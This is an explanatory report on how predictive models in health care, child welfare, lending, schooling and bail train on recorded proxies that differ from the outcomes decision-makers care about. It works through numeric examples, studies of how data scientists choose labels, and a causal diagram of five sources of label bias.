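# Target Outcomes and Their Proxies: Measurement Error in What Decision Systems Predict

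## What decision-makers want to know and what models predict

Hospitals, courts, child welfare agencies, schools and employers use predictive models to help make decisions about individual people. A predictive model is a computer program that uses facts already on file to estimate what will happen to a person. A judge may see a score for the risk that a defendant will commit another crime before trial, and a hospital may get a list of patients whose health seems likely to decline. Developers train the model on thousands of past cases, each containing some facts (age, diagnoses, earlier arrests) and a *label*, which records how the case turned out. The model then searches for the pattern that best connects the facts with the label.

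A label has to be something that was recorded, and what a judge or physician wants to know often wasn't. Courts have records of arrests and convictions, but not of crimes that never came to light. Hospital databases list bills and diagnoses, but not how ill each patient is. Developers therefore choose a recorded quantity that seems close enough and train the model to predict it. This substitution can cause errors that the usual tests of a model don't detect.

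### A clinic looks for patients who need care

A clinic has a limited number of places in a programme of extra care, and its physicians want to give them to the patients with the greatest medical need. Because the clinic has years of billing data and sick people tend to cost more, its developers build a model that predicts which patients will be costly next year. But a patient who lives far from a hospital or can't take time off work may be very ill and cost almost nothing, while a patient with good insurance and a mild complaint may be costly because they see a specialist every month. This example simplifies a real case, in which a well-known audit of a US health algorithm examined the use of cost in place of need.

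Medical need, the "toxicity" of an online comment and an employee's job performance are all *constructs*, concepts that nobody can observe directly. In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) write Y* for the *target outcome*, the outcome that the decision-maker cares about, and Y for the *proxy*, the recorded label that the model predicts in its place. In the clinic, Y* is whether a patient will need extra care, and Y is whether the patient's bills will pass some threshold. The model predicts Y from *covariates*, X, such as age and past diagnoses.

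*Outcome measurement error* is a systematic difference between the target outcome and its proxy. Bills might instead differ from need only by random noise, unrelated to anything else about the patient. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) prove in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* that in this case, giving a model more information still generally improves its predictions of need. They also prove that this guarantee fails when the error is systematic, as it is if living far from a hospital lowers ill people's bills.

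Anyone who trains a model on bills has adopted a *measurement model*, a rule that links the recorded data to the target outcome, even if nobody stated it. The clinic's rule is that high bills mean high need. A measure's *construct validity* is how well it captures the concept it is meant to measure. Developers can check how well a model predicts bills by using held-out cases, but they can't establish construct validity this way because those cases don't record need either.

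### A perfect test score and sixty missed patients

Suppose that 200 of the clinic's 1,000 patients will need extra care next year. Of those 200, 140 will have bills above the threshold, and so will 30 of the patients who won't need extra care.

| | High bills (Y = 1) | Low bills (Y = 0) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs extra care (Y* = 1) | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| Doesn't need it (Y* = 0) | 30 | 770 | 800 |
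| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

Two rates describe the error in the label itself, before any model is involved. The *proxy false positive rate*, alpha (α), is the chance that the proxy is positive when the target outcome is negative, here 30 out of 800, or 3.75%. The *proxy false negative rate*, beta (β), is the chance that the proxy is negative when the target outcome is positive, here 60 out of 200, or 30%.

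If the clinic had a model that predicted the bills perfectly, the model would score 100% in testing. But enrolling the 170 patients it selects would leave out 60 of the 200 who need care. Measured against need, the model's accuracy would be 91%, which is high only because most of the patients are well. The clinic could not calculate that figure, because the rows of the table exist only in the example. More billing data or a better algorithm would not recover the 60, because the model already predicts the bills perfectly. Guerdan and colleagues recommend a thought experiment of this kind, the "Oracle Test", which they credit to Chouldechova and co-authors. It involves imagining a model that predicts the proxy perfectly and asking what concerns remain.

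The worse model can even get the higher test score. Suppose a second model picks out 190 patients. Of these, 180 need care, including 40 of the 60 with low bills, and the other 10 don't need care but have high bills. The model makes 60 mistakes when judged against the billing record, so it scores 94%, but it makes only 30 when judged against need, so its true accuracy is 97%. A clinic that compares the two models on its own data will choose the first, which misses 60 ill patients, over the second, which misses 20.

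Most real models produce a probability for each patient and not a flat yes or no. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, give the equation that connects the two risks. Leaving aside for a moment what the clinic decides, it is:

chance of high bills = (1 − β) × chance of need + α × (1 − chance of need)

The first part counts patients who need care and have the bills, and the second counts those who have the bills but don't need care. For the clinic as a whole, this gives 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.0375 × 0.8 = 0.17, which matches the 170 patients in the table. A patient with a 60% chance of needing care gets a score of 43.5%. If the clinic enrols only patients who score above 50%, it turns this patient away, even though they more likely than not need the programme.

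The equation assumes that α and β are the same for all patients, regardless of their covariates. If that holds, and α and β add up to less than 1, the scores are wrong but their order is right, so a clinic that fills its places from the top of the list selects the same patients as it would with correct scores. If the error rates differ between patients, the order can be wrong too. For example, if β is 50% in a remote village and 30% in town, with α unchanged, a villager with a 60% chance of needing care scores 31.5%, while a townsperson with a 45% chance scores 33.6%.

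### How to read a causal diagram

Error rates measure how often bills and need part ways but give no reason for it. For that, researchers draw a *causal diagram*, a graph whose arrows show which quantities influence which. A simple one for the clinic has two arrows:

medical need → bills ← access to care

An arrow means that changing the first quantity would change the second, but not the other way round. *A causal framework for the drivers of animal social network structure*, a biology paper with a plain introduction to these graphs, explains arrows in terms of intervention. If a patient became sicker, the bills would tend to rise. If the hospital doubled its prices, the bills would also rise, but the patient would not become sicker. The arrow doesn't show the size or mathematical form of the effect.

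Leaving an arrow out of a causal diagram is a stronger claim than drawing one. *Use of directed acyclic graphs (DAGs) to identify confounders*, a review of causal diagrams in health research, points out that a missing arrow asserts an effect of exactly zero, while a drawn arrow allows an effect of any size. A developer who draws only the arrow from need to bills is therefore claiming that distance and insurance don't affect what a patient costs, apart from any effect they have on need. The review also advises researchers to include quantities they can't measure, which is essential here because need is one of them.

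With both arrows in place, the diagram suggests that if two patients have the same bills but one has poor access to care, that patient is probably sicker, since it took more illness to produce the same bills. The billing data alone would not suggest this. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues reason the same way about arrests, which depend both on what people do and on how heavily the police patrol their neighbourhood.

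The clinic's decision adds two more arrows. One runs from the decision to need, because enrolment can make patients healthier, and the other runs to bills, because enrolment can also raise patients' costs. Need and bills are *decision-dependent outcomes* because the decision that the model informs also changes what the model is meant to predict. Guerdan and colleagues trace four of their five sources of bias in labels to this dependence. The fifth, measurement error, can arise with or without it.

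### What would have happened otherwise

Once decisions change outcomes, "will this patient need care?" is an incomplete question. It needs an "if". A *potential outcome* is the outcome that a person would have under a given decision, whether or not anybody made that decision. With two possible decisions, 0 for leaving the patient out of the programme and 1 for enrolling the patient, there are two target outcomes, Y₀* and Y₁*, and two proxies, Y₀ and Y₁. Guerdan and colleagues illustrate all four with one patient at risk of a heart attack:

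| Decision | What happens to the patient | What goes into the medical record |
|---|---|---|
| Left out (the actual decision) | Heart attack (Y₀* = 1) | No heart attack (Y₀ = 0) |
| Enrolled (the decision not made) | No heart attack (Y₁* = 0) | Heart attack, diagnosed in error (Y₁ = 1) |

The developers see only one of these four values, the 0 in the top right-hand corner. To them, the patient stayed out of the programme and appears to have been fine. Seeing a second copy of the patient, enrolled and followed through the same records, would mislead them further, because the two recorded values would suggest that the programme causes a heart attack when it actually prevents one.

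The error rates must therefore also be conditional on the decision. Enrolled patients see clinicians more often, and closer supervision generates costs whether or not a patient is very ill, which would tend to lower β and raise α. Guerdan and colleagues call this *treatment-conditional* error and give each decision its own pair of rates.

The decision-maker must specify which potential outcome to predict. A clinic that wants to help those who would otherwise fare worst needs to predict Y₀*, the outcome without the programme. A judge considering bail needs to know what a defendant would do if released. Past records mix people who received different decisions, so predicting the recorded outcome is not the same as predicting either of these.

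### Older versions of the problem

Drug researchers faced the same problem decades ago. A trial that waits for patients to die or have strokes is slow, so researchers often measure a *surrogate endpoint*, an earlier event that they believe leads to the one that matters. Ellenberg (1993), in *Surrogate endpoints*, gives blood pressure as a case where this works. Lowering it doesn't improve a patient's wellbeing that day, but trials had provided ample evidence that it reduces heart attacks and strokes. The makers of a new drug therefore only needed to show that it lowered blood pressure.

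The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial is the standard warning about relying on a surrogate outcome. After a heart attack, some patients have irregular extra heartbeats, and physicians hoped that drugs which suppressed these beats would also prevent sudden death. The trial randomly assigned patients to a drug or a placebo. It enrolled only patients whose extra beats a drug could suppress, so the treatment had already succeeded on the surrogate. Journal Watch (1991) gives the final count for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. After an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%). The drugs must also have affected survival through some causal path other than suppressing the beats, and the investigators could not explain it.

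According to the statistician Ross Prentice, quoted in *Informed decision‐making*, a review of the statistical methods, a safe surrogate should "yield unambiguous information about differential treatment effects on the true endpoint". The key condition is that once the surrogate is known, knowing which treatment a patient received adds nothing to the forecast of the true endpoint. This condition is demanding, and a surrogate that is merely correlated with the outcome in ordinary patients doesn't meet it. Testing it also requires data on both the surrogate and the true endpoint, which drug trials can collect but the clinic in the example doesn't have.

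In 1975 the management scholar Steven Kerr described a similar problem in *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*. One of his examples is the university that hopes for good teaching but rewards professors for publications. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021) applied the phrase to algorithms in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*. They use health care examples to argue that a model predicting a badly measured proxy can reproduce racial bias and spread it at scale. In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) apply the idea to models of human behaviour, which they think should infer people's mental states as well as predict what they do. The comparison with Kerr is limited because his folly works through incentives. Professors respond to what earns promotion, whereas the clinic's model fails even though no patient is trying to raise their costs.

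### Guerdan's papers and a clash of words

Luke Guerdan has worked on this problem with several groups of co-authors. Two of their papers appeared in 2023 at FAccT, the computing conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. *Ground(less) Truth* classifies the ways labels mislead, and *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* offers a correction for cases where the decision affects the outcome. For *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025), Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and healthcare about how they arrive at a label. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), a working paper that Guerdan co-wrote, argues more broadly that predictive systems act as policy interventions once an organisation uses them.

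These papers do not use the term "target variable" consistently. In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan and colleagues use it for Y*, the outcome that nobody recorded. In ordinary machine learning it means the column that the model predicts, and Guerdan and colleagues use it that way in the interview study. A patient's bills are thus a stand-in for the target variable in the 2023 paper but the target variable itself in the 2025 one. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues use "true label" and "proxy label", and call the error between them "label bias". From here on, this report uses "target outcome" for Y* and "proxy" for Y. It uses "target variable" only in the phrase "target variable bias", which *Ground(less) Truth* uses for its five sources of bias taken together.

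## How data scientists settle on a label to predict

The developers of the clinic's model chose bills as the label because the clinic already had them. Most real teams take longer to choose. They begin with a vague goal, try a label, discover that the data are missing or that the model predicts badly, and try another. After a few rounds, the label can differ greatly from the goal, even though each step seemed sensible to the team.

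### From a good customer to a credit score

Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, describe this happening at a large US e-commerce company. One of them worked there as a data scientist for six months in 2017 and conducted more than fifty interviews. A subsidiary they call CarCorp sells car dealers the details of people who want a car loan but have poor credit or little credit history. The trade calls these people "leads". CarCorp wanted to improve the quality of its leads so that dealers would keep paying for them.

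Before CarCorp could predict the quality of a lead, it had to define it. The business staff agreed that a good lead brought the dealer business, which they took to mean someone the dealer could finance. The obvious label was the dealer's past decision to approve or refuse a loan, but few dealers shared those decisions with CarCorp. The analysts instead used credit scores, which they knew dealers cared about. CarCorp had scores for only about a tenth of its leads, and only as ranges, whose cutoffs varied by supplier. According to market research and trade gossip, applicants with scores above 500 were much more likely to get a loan, so the team settled on a yes-or-no label for whether a lead's score was above that threshold.

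The model was at best slightly more accurate than a coin flip. Many leads had scores recorded only as 476 to 525, a range that straddles the threshold. Adding free tax data by postcode didn't help. The team considered buying a commercial dataset but couldn't tell whether it would help without buying it. Two months later the company halted the project. One business analyst blamed the difficulty of telling people with poor credit apart. That explains why the last label was hard to predict, but it has little to do with the original question of what makes a good lead.

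Changing the label also changed who could lose out. If the team had predicted dealers' decisions, each lead would have gone to the dealer most likely to approve it. That would have helped more people find a loan, but it would have repeated any prejudice in the dealers' earlier choices. Under the 500 rule, people below the threshold might never reach a dealer, although dealers might see some of the kinds of applicants they used to refuse. Passi and Barocas don't say which label is fairer, and they report that the team never explicitly debated the ethics of the choice.

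*Multi-Target Multiplicity* (Watson-Daniels, 2023) offers a way to measure how much the choice of label matters. Several models can predict the same label almost equally well and still disagree about individual people. On a healthcare dataset, switching to another reasonable label could change the results more than switching between such models.

### Fifteen interviews about making do

The interviews for *Measurement as Bricolage* cover a wider range of projects than the single failed one at CarCorp. Between September and December 2023, Guerdan and colleagues spoke to eight data scientists in education and seven in healthcare, for about an hour each. Participants first talked through a past project, including any doubts they had about the label.

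The participants then worked on an invented problem. Those in healthcare imagined a model that would help an emergency department find patients with high "medical acuity". They had five recorded outcomes to choose from, including admission to hospital, death in hospital and a twelve-hour stay. Those in education imagined a model that would find pupils at academic risk, with outcomes such as dropping out or poor final-year grades. The interviewer told them how common each outcome was and asked which would make better or worse labels, then showed them how well models predicted each one and asked again.

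Measurement theory, as the social sciences teach it, prescribes defining the concept first, then designing a measure of it, then collecting the data. The participants usually had the data first and looked for a label in it, an approach that fits *bricolage*, the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss's term for making things out of whatever is at hand. They judged each candidate label by five criteria.

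| Criterion | Question | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Does the label capture the concept? | A long stay in an emergency department may reflect short staffing, not severe illness |
| Predictive performance | Can a model predict the label well? | A diabetes project gave up on heart disease because it was hard to predict |
| Simplicity | Can colleagues understand and maintain the model? | An essay-scoring team rejected a model with several outcomes because it made the code less reliable |
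| Resource requirements | What would better data cost? | A maths tutoring company did not want to take up lesson time with more tests |
| Portability | Will the label work elsewhere? | A veterinary project used coarse health information so that its model could work in different clinics |

When a label failed on one of these, participants changed it, and Guerdan and colleagues sort the changes into five strategies. The quickest is *piggybacking*, which means reusing what an earlier project did. The essay-scoring team, whose software gave marks from one to six, adopted its field's usual metric, which penalises large disagreements with human graders more than small ones. The model that did best on this metric almost never gave a six. Some pupils submitted an essay thirty or more times trying to get a perfect mark, and the team eventually chose a different metric.

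*Composing* means building one label out of several outcomes. One participant wanted to predict the "academic work ethic" of new university students, which no school records. The participant predicted each student's school grades from their standardised test scores and treated the gap between actual and predicted grades as work ethic. Students whose grades were lower than predicted counted as poor workers. While teaching a first-year class, the participant found that students with low predicted work ethic were more willing to copy homework. Predicted work ethic also correlated with staying on and graduating. These findings give the label some support, but an evening job or a long illness could also make grades lower than test scores suggest, and might make a student more likely to leave.

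Two participants used *bridging*, which requires a trusted measure for at least a few people. The tutoring company wanted to know whether rewriting its lessons had helped weak readers, but it had reading test scores from only a small fraction of schools. Its data scientist trained a model to estimate those scores from how pupils worked through an early lesson, checked the estimates where real scores existed, and used the model to identify weak readers at the other schools. The clinic in the earlier example could do the same if physicians assessed the needs of even a few hundred patients.

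*Refining* involves smaller adjustments. In the veterinary project, a data scientist and a vet wrote rules for deciding from an animal's records whether it had a given disease. They read the clinical notes to find animals the rules had misclassified, added a rule (about white blood cell counts, for example), and repeated this twenty to thirty times. The data scientist was content with about 10% of diseases mislabelled as long as the definition covered the disease's main features. Whether 10% is acceptable depends on which animals are mislabelled, because errors scattered at random are much less harmful than errors concentrated in, say, one breed.

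### Why labels that are easy to predict tend to win

The fifth strategy, *swapping*, replaces one outcome with another. A participant wanted to predict the health complications of diabetes and began with heart disease, which was hard to predict from the available blood and urine markers. The participant switched to kidney function, and the predictions improved. But some of the markers the model used were closely related to the definition of the kidney outcome, so the model was partly predicting kidney measurements from other kidney measurements. The model would also count a patient with healthy kidneys and a failing heart as free of complications. The participant knew about the overlap and accepted it because the project was only meant to demonstrate a new method, but said it would have mattered more in a clinic.

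Guerdan and colleagues found that participants in several projects relaxed their standards for validity when this made a model simpler or cheaper, when they thought they could compensate elsewhere (by changing the user interface, for instance), or when the stakes seemed low. They were often stricter about predictive performance. One participant used an AUROC of 0.7 as the cut-off for going ahead with a project.

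The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures how well a model ranks people. It is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person with a positive label than to a randomly chosen person with a negative label. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Because the calculation uses the recorded label, the clinic's perfect predictor of bills would have an AUROC of 1 even though it would miss sixty patients who need care.

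Setting a minimum AUROC is reasonable, since a model that can't rank people is useless, but teams rarely set a minimum for validity. Suppose a team is choosing between a label that is close to the target outcome and gives an AUROC of 0.66, and one that is further away and gives 0.80. A minimum between those values rules out the first label, while the second stays in because nobody has a number for how far it is from the target outcome. Guerdan and colleagues explain the imbalance in much the same way, noting that performance fits into a single figure while a judgement about validity has to draw on several kinds of evidence. They call the gradual loosening of a standard over repeated rounds of changes "standard erosion".

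### The coeliac project

Only one participant described abandoning a project over a flaw that no change of label could fix. The project aimed to flag patients in a general clinic who were at risk of coeliac disease, an immune reaction to gluten. An early model accurately predicted the results of coeliac tests, but the only patients with results were those who had already looked ill to a physician. The clinic intended to use the model on everyone, and the data contained no evidence of how it would perform on patients no physician had suspected.

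Testing the model on held-out cases would not have exposed this, because those patients had looked ill too. The participant found the problem by asking how the people in the dataset differed from the people who would walk into the clinic. The project had strong support and was moving towards completion, but the participant stopped it because the team couldn't find a workable way around the flaw. The participant, who had trained in machine learning, only later came across case-control methods, in which researchers select people according to whether they have a disease and allow for that selection in the analysis. Guerdan and colleagues describe these methods as tailor-made for the project's data.

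### Measuring poverty or predicting a survey

The philosopher Alexander Mussgnug has a broader explanation for why validity gets so little attention, which Guerdan and colleagues take up. He calls it "predictive reframing". Researchers who want to know how poor a region is may train a model on satellite images to reproduce the results of a poverty survey, and then say that the model "predicts poverty". They have replaced a question about measurement (how poor is this place?) with one about prediction (what would the survey result be?). Because a performance score shows how well the model predicts the survey results, they can leave the measurement question alone.

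The interviews partly support Mussgnug. Several participants were using prediction to measure something that already existed, such as the "authenticity" of a pupil's writing, and they relied heavily on predictive performance to judge their work. But Guerdan and colleagues disagree with him about validity, because their participants did think about it, although they seldom used the formal vocabulary. One compared how common a disease appeared to be in diagnostic codes with how common it should have been. The essay-scoring team printed out essays and asked former teachers to explain the marks. Another participant ran a field study to see whether a model that highlighted relevant parts of medical records saved clinicians time.

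This disagreement is smaller than it looks, because people can worry about validity and still compromise on it to meet a deadline or performance target, as some of the same participants did. And Mussgnug argues in *AI Operationalism* that naivety or negligence can't fully explain why poverty researchers treat a concept and its measure as the same thing.

### Should anyone try to stop the improvising?

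Guerdan and colleagues think researchers should help data scientists improvise better rather than insist on the order that measurement theory prescribes. They argue that a team working with old hospital or school records can't go back and design the measure first, and that limited data can lead to good ideas. The data scientist at the tutoring company said that with unlimited data the team would have collected test scores and never thought of using the early lesson. They compare this approach to town planning and software development, where rigid plans have often done worse than gradual adjustment.

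The interviews are good evidence that data scientists improvise because they have to. They are much weaker evidence that improvising produces valid labels, since Guerdan and colleagues relied on participants' accounts of their projects and did not check the labels independently. The coeliac project is even some evidence that it doesn't. Working closely with the data had produced an accurate model, but the flaw came to light through the kind of question that a team following measurement theory would ask at the start.

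Some researchers want data scientists to pre-register their projects, fixing the label and the rest of the plan before training any model. Guerdan and colleagues compare this to blindfolding the improviser. Their own proposal still borrows from the top-down approach, because a team would set a minimum standard for every criterion, including validity, before trying out labels. The team could then change the label as often as it liked, but would have to stop if no label met all the standards. This would address the imbalance directly if the team could find a usable test of validity, which is harder than choosing a minimum AUROC.

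A sample of fifteen people can show a range of habits but not how common each one is. Guerdan and colleagues recruited through their own professional networks and chose people with experience in education or healthcare, a method known as purposive sampling. Many of the cases they quote come from very experienced practitioners, and beginners may have fewer strategies. The clinicians and teachers who helped shape the labels did not take part. Guerdan and colleagues could have counted how many participants in the invented task changed their minds after seeing which outcome was easiest to predict, but they report only themes and quotations from it.

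### Software for choosing a label

Most tools for data scientists take the label as given. Guerdan and colleagues know of only two systems designed to help people choose one.

Sivaraman, Buck and colleagues (2025), in *Tempo*, present a program in which a data scientist writes short, readable queries that specify which people to include, which facts to use and what to predict. The program immediately trains a rough model, and an expert in the field can then look at the groups for whom the model predicts the outcome most often or makes the most mistakes. The program also warns the user when five facts alone predict the label almost as well as the full set, which may mean that an expert would learn little from the model.

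In one trial, pharmacy researchers wanted to predict which home-care patients would return to hospital within thirty days. Their first model had an AUROC of 0.585. The program displayed a warning that a history of heart failure, kidney disease or cancer was nearly enough to make the same predictions, and a pharmacy expert said that such a model would surprise nobody. The expert was more interested in preventable readmissions, such as when patients had not taken their medicines. To look for causes of readmission within a single disease, the team then built a model for kidney patients only. There were just 1,849 of them, and the AUROC fell to 0.51. The team's third idea was to compare home care with nursing facilities, but they did not find a label that clearly worked.

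Finding this out early saves months of work on a model that nobody will use. Tempo doesn't correct the bias towards labels that are easy to predict, because it calculates predictive performance automatically but relies on experts to notice when a label isn't valid. Sivaraman and colleagues did most of the data preparation and early modelling themselves, and they have not compared teams that use Tempo with teams that don't.

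The other system, *FairTargetSim* (Gala, Phillips-Brown and colleagues, 2024), is a teaching tool in which the user imagines building a hiring algorithm. The user defines a "good" employee twice, each time using sliders to give different weights to five mental traits, such as memory and attention. The simulator uses real people's scores on cognitive tests. It labels some of the high scorers under each definition as good employees, trains a model on each set of labels, and shows how the two models differ in, for example, the shares of men and women they select. The differences are often large. Gala and colleagues have yet to study whether using the simulator changes how people build or choose algorithms. The simulator also has no data on job performance, so a user can see that the two definitions favour different applicants but not which applicants would do the work better.

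## How labels arise, and five ways they mislead

Other people's decisions shape the data in a column before a data scientist chooses it as the label, as physicians' choices about whom to test did in the coeliac project. To find such problems early, Guerdan and colleagues trace a label back through the events that produced it and draw those events as a causal diagram in *Ground(less) Truth*. Their diagram has five quantities, compared with three in the diagram of the clinic's bills, and covers courts, banks, schools and child welfare agencies as well as hospitals.

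### Drawing the diagram one node at a time

Child welfare hotlines in the United States take more than four million calls a year about suspected abuse or neglect. A worker decides whether to "screen in" each call, which means opening an investigation into the family. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2019) uses the hotline as its main example, and every node of the diagram has a counterpart in that example.

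The covariates, X, are the facts on file, such as the details of the call and the history of everyone involved. A model can use all of them, but the worker may not see them all, because the files are long or the agency withholds some.

Z stands for information that people have and the model doesn't, such as how frightened the caller sounded. Guerdan and colleagues call these facts *model unobservables*. The training data sometimes includes a few of them, such as race or sex, that developers must leave out of the finished model for legal reasons.

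The decision, D, combines a human judgement with an algorithm's prediction. Before the agency has a model, D is the human judgement alone, and the agency's first model learns from data from that period. Afterwards, the worker may see a score before deciding, or software may combine the score and the judgement in some other way.

The target outcome, Y*, is whether the child suffers maltreatment. The proxy, Y, is whether anyone calls the hotline about the child again within six months.

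| Connection | What it asserts at the hotline |
|---|---|
| X → D | The family's file influences the worker and determines the model's score |
| Z → D | What only the worker knows influences the worker but not the model |
| D → Y* | An investigation can change whether the child comes to harm |
| D → Y | An investigation can change whether anyone calls again, even if the harm stays the same |
| Y* → Y | Harm to the child makes another call more likely |
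| X and Z with Y* and Y | The facts about a family go together with the outcomes, but the direction varies |

The last row has no arrows because cause and effect can run either way. Poverty may contribute to neglect, so the arrow would run from the covariates to the outcome. In medicine the arrow often runs the other way, because a disease produces the test results and the entries in a patient's history.

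Guerdan and colleagues built this diagram by collecting documented failures from courts, child welfare, medicine and hiring, drafting graphs that could describe them all, and then looking for counterexamples. The diagram therefore fits those fields well, but a developer in another field would have to check each arrow again.

### Does the decision change the outcome?

The two arrows that leave D matter most. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* explains why with two parables. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella needs only a forecast of rain, because carrying an umbrella doesn't affect the weather. A physician deciding whether to prescribe a drug needs more than a forecast of the patient's health, because the drug is supposed to change it.

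Bail, loans, hiring and medical treatment resemble the drug because their outcomes are decision-dependent. Counting the jellybeans in a picture, estimating forest cover from satellite images and rating how toxic a comment is resemble the umbrella, because the prediction doesn't change what is being predicted. Guerdan and colleagues argue that tasks of the drug type are open to all five biases, while tasks of the umbrella type are open only to outcome measurement error. That error is tiny for jellybean counts but can be large for toxicity ratings, which depend on who the rater is, where they saw the comment and what instructions they had.

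The boundary depends on how people use a prediction as well as on its subject. An estimate of a house's price might affect the sale if it appears on a popular property website, but a laboratory volunteer's guess at what the house sold for can't. Laboratory experiments on how people work with models mostly leave out the arrows from D, although most of the systems that organisations use have them.

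The coeliac project is a harder case. A physician's decision to order a test determines whether a result exists but doesn't cause coeliac disease, so there is an arrow from D to Y but none from D to Y*. Guerdan and colleagues use a single arrow from the decision to a box containing both outcomes as shorthand for two arrows. Anyone applying the diagram should draw the two arrows separately, because a label can depend on past decisions even when the illness doesn't.

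Umbrella tasks can also have sampling problems. A model trained only on pictures of small jars will probably do badly on large ones. Guerdan and colleagues accept that any data collected non-randomly can cause problems, and claim only that past decisions are not the source of those problems in these tasks.

### Five parts of the diagram, five biases

Outcome measurement error arises on the connection between the two outcomes:

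target outcome → proxy

A company that wants to hire people who will do good work may train a model on managers' reviews of its current staff. The reviews depend partly on the work and partly on how well each manager gets on with each employee. A model that predicts the reviews perfectly will also favour the sort of people managers like.

*Intervention effects* arise because past decisions changed what happened:

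decision → target outcome and proxy

If an investigation protects a child and nobody calls again, the original call looks like a false alarm in the records. As Coston and colleagues point out, a model trained on those records underestimates the risk of doing nothing for the families who responded well to intervention. If tested against the same records, a model that correctly predicted the risk a child would face without an investigation would score poorly, because it would predict harm that investigators went on to prevent.

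With *selective labels*, the decision determines whether there is anything to record:

decision → label present or missing

A bank never learns whether the applicants it turned away would have repaid. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) gave this problem its name and uses bail as its example. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that a model trained on such data makes estimates about people whom an expert has already selected. The bank's model estimates how often people default when a loan officer expected them to repay, but the bank uses it for every applicant.

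The hotline shows how selective labels differ from intervention effects. Any child can be the subject of another call, so a label based on repeat calls exists for every case, although an investigation may have changed its value. The agency sees foster care placement only for cases it investigated. Developers who switch labels therefore replace one bias with the other.

*Selection bias* concerns who received which decision:

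covariates and unrecorded information → decision → label

Suppose a bank approved 900 of 1,000 salaried applicants but only 10 of 1,000 self-employed ones. Its repayment records would contain far less information about self-employed borrowers than about salaried ones. If loan officers chose purely from the file, the ten are at least comparable with other self-employed applicants with similar files, and the problem is the small sample. If the bank had approved none, its data would contain no information about how self-employed borrowers repay. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* cites lending research in which tests on approved applicants gave a misleading picture of a model's accuracy and fairness for all applicants.

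*Confounding* occurs when something outside the file influenced both the decision and the outcome:

decision ← unrecorded information → target outcome

Perhaps the loan officer approved those ten because they had full order books. If so, they were better risks than other self-employed people with identical files, and collecting thousands more such cases would not help. At the hotline, a worker who hears fear in a caller's voice may be more likely to investigate, and the child may also be in more danger. The calls that nobody investigated would then be the less alarming ones, and a developer would use those calls to learn what happens when the agency does nothing.

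Coston and colleagues assume there is no confounding of this kind. They call the assumption untestable but think it may be reasonable for the hotline, because the file contains most of what call workers use. Guerdan and colleagues cite studies in which child welfare workers worried about what the model leaves out.

The four biases that depend on past decisions tend to occur together, and correcting one often leaves the others in place. For example, a bank could give its self-employed borrowers extra weight to make up for their small number, but that weight would go to the people with full order books.

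### Which "if" to predict

Guerdan and colleagues describe two common situations in which an organisation has to predict what would happen under a particular decision. In one, which they call *selective intervention*, an organisation gives help or attention to people who would be at high risk without it. For example, the developers of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a model for a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania, wanted to estimate the risk of maltreatment before the county stepped in. Such a model has to predict Y₀*, the outcome if the organisation does nothing.

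In *selective opportunity*, the organisation hands out something people want, such as a loan, a job, a university place or release before trial, and tries to avoid bad results. The model has to predict Y₁*, the outcome if the person gets it.

In both situations, the missing information tends to be about the people at highest risk. A school that has always tutored its weakest pupils has little evidence of how they would do without tutoring, and a court that has always jailed the defendants it feared most has little evidence of what they would do if released.

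### A tutoring programme from start to finish

A school wants to offer maths tutoring to the pupils who would otherwise fall behind. This is selective intervention, so the target outcome is whether a pupil would learn the year's maths without tutoring. The proxy is the end-of-year test. The covariates include past grades and absences. Teachers also know things that aren't on file, such as which pupils care for a sick parent.

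Suppose a school has 100 pupils with poor grades. Without tutoring, 50 of them would fail the test, but tutoring cuts the chance of failure to 20%. Last year the school tutored 80 of them, chosen more or less at random. Sixteen of those 80 failed, as did 10 of the 20 without a tutor, for a total of 26. Another 100 pupils had middling grades and no tutor, and 30 of them failed.

A model trained on last year's results predicts a 26% risk of failing for pupils with poor grades and a 30% risk for those with middling grades. If the school therefore moves its tutors to the middling group, failures among the pupils with poor grades rise from 26 to 50. Every pupil had a test result and all the results were recorded correctly, so the mistake comes entirely from intervention effects.

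The developers could instead look only at pupils who had no tutor. Ten of the 20 with poor grades failed, which gives the correct risk of 50%. This works because the school chose whom to tutor at random. If teachers had used what they knew to choose the pupils who were struggling most, the 20 left over would have been the ones who were coping. If only 6 of them had failed, the estimate would have been 30%, the same as for the middling group, and confounding would have hidden the difference the developers were looking for.

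The test may also mismeasure learning, and tutoring can make that error worse. If tutors spend their time rehearsing old exam questions, marks may rise more than understanding does. In the diagram, this effect is an arrow from the decision to the proxy that bypasses the target outcome.

### A bail decision from start to finish

A judge deciding on bail grants or withholds an opportunity, in this case release before trial. The file contains the charge and the defendant's earlier record, but the judge also sees the defendant's manner and whether any family came to court. The target outcome is whether the defendant would flee or commit a crime if released, and the proxy is a missed court date or a new arrest.

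D is more complicated here than a yes or no. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* notes that a judge may set bail, and a defendant who can't pay it may stay in jail. Whether a label exists then depends on the defendant's ability to pay as well as on the judge. Defendants in jail can't miss a court date, so if a developer records "no missed date" for all of them, the model will learn to rate the defendants judges considered riskiest as the safest.

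Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, faced this gap in data on 758,027 people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They knew which released defendants had missed court, but not which jailed defendants would have done so. For some calculations, they filled the gap with the outcomes of released defendants who had similar files.

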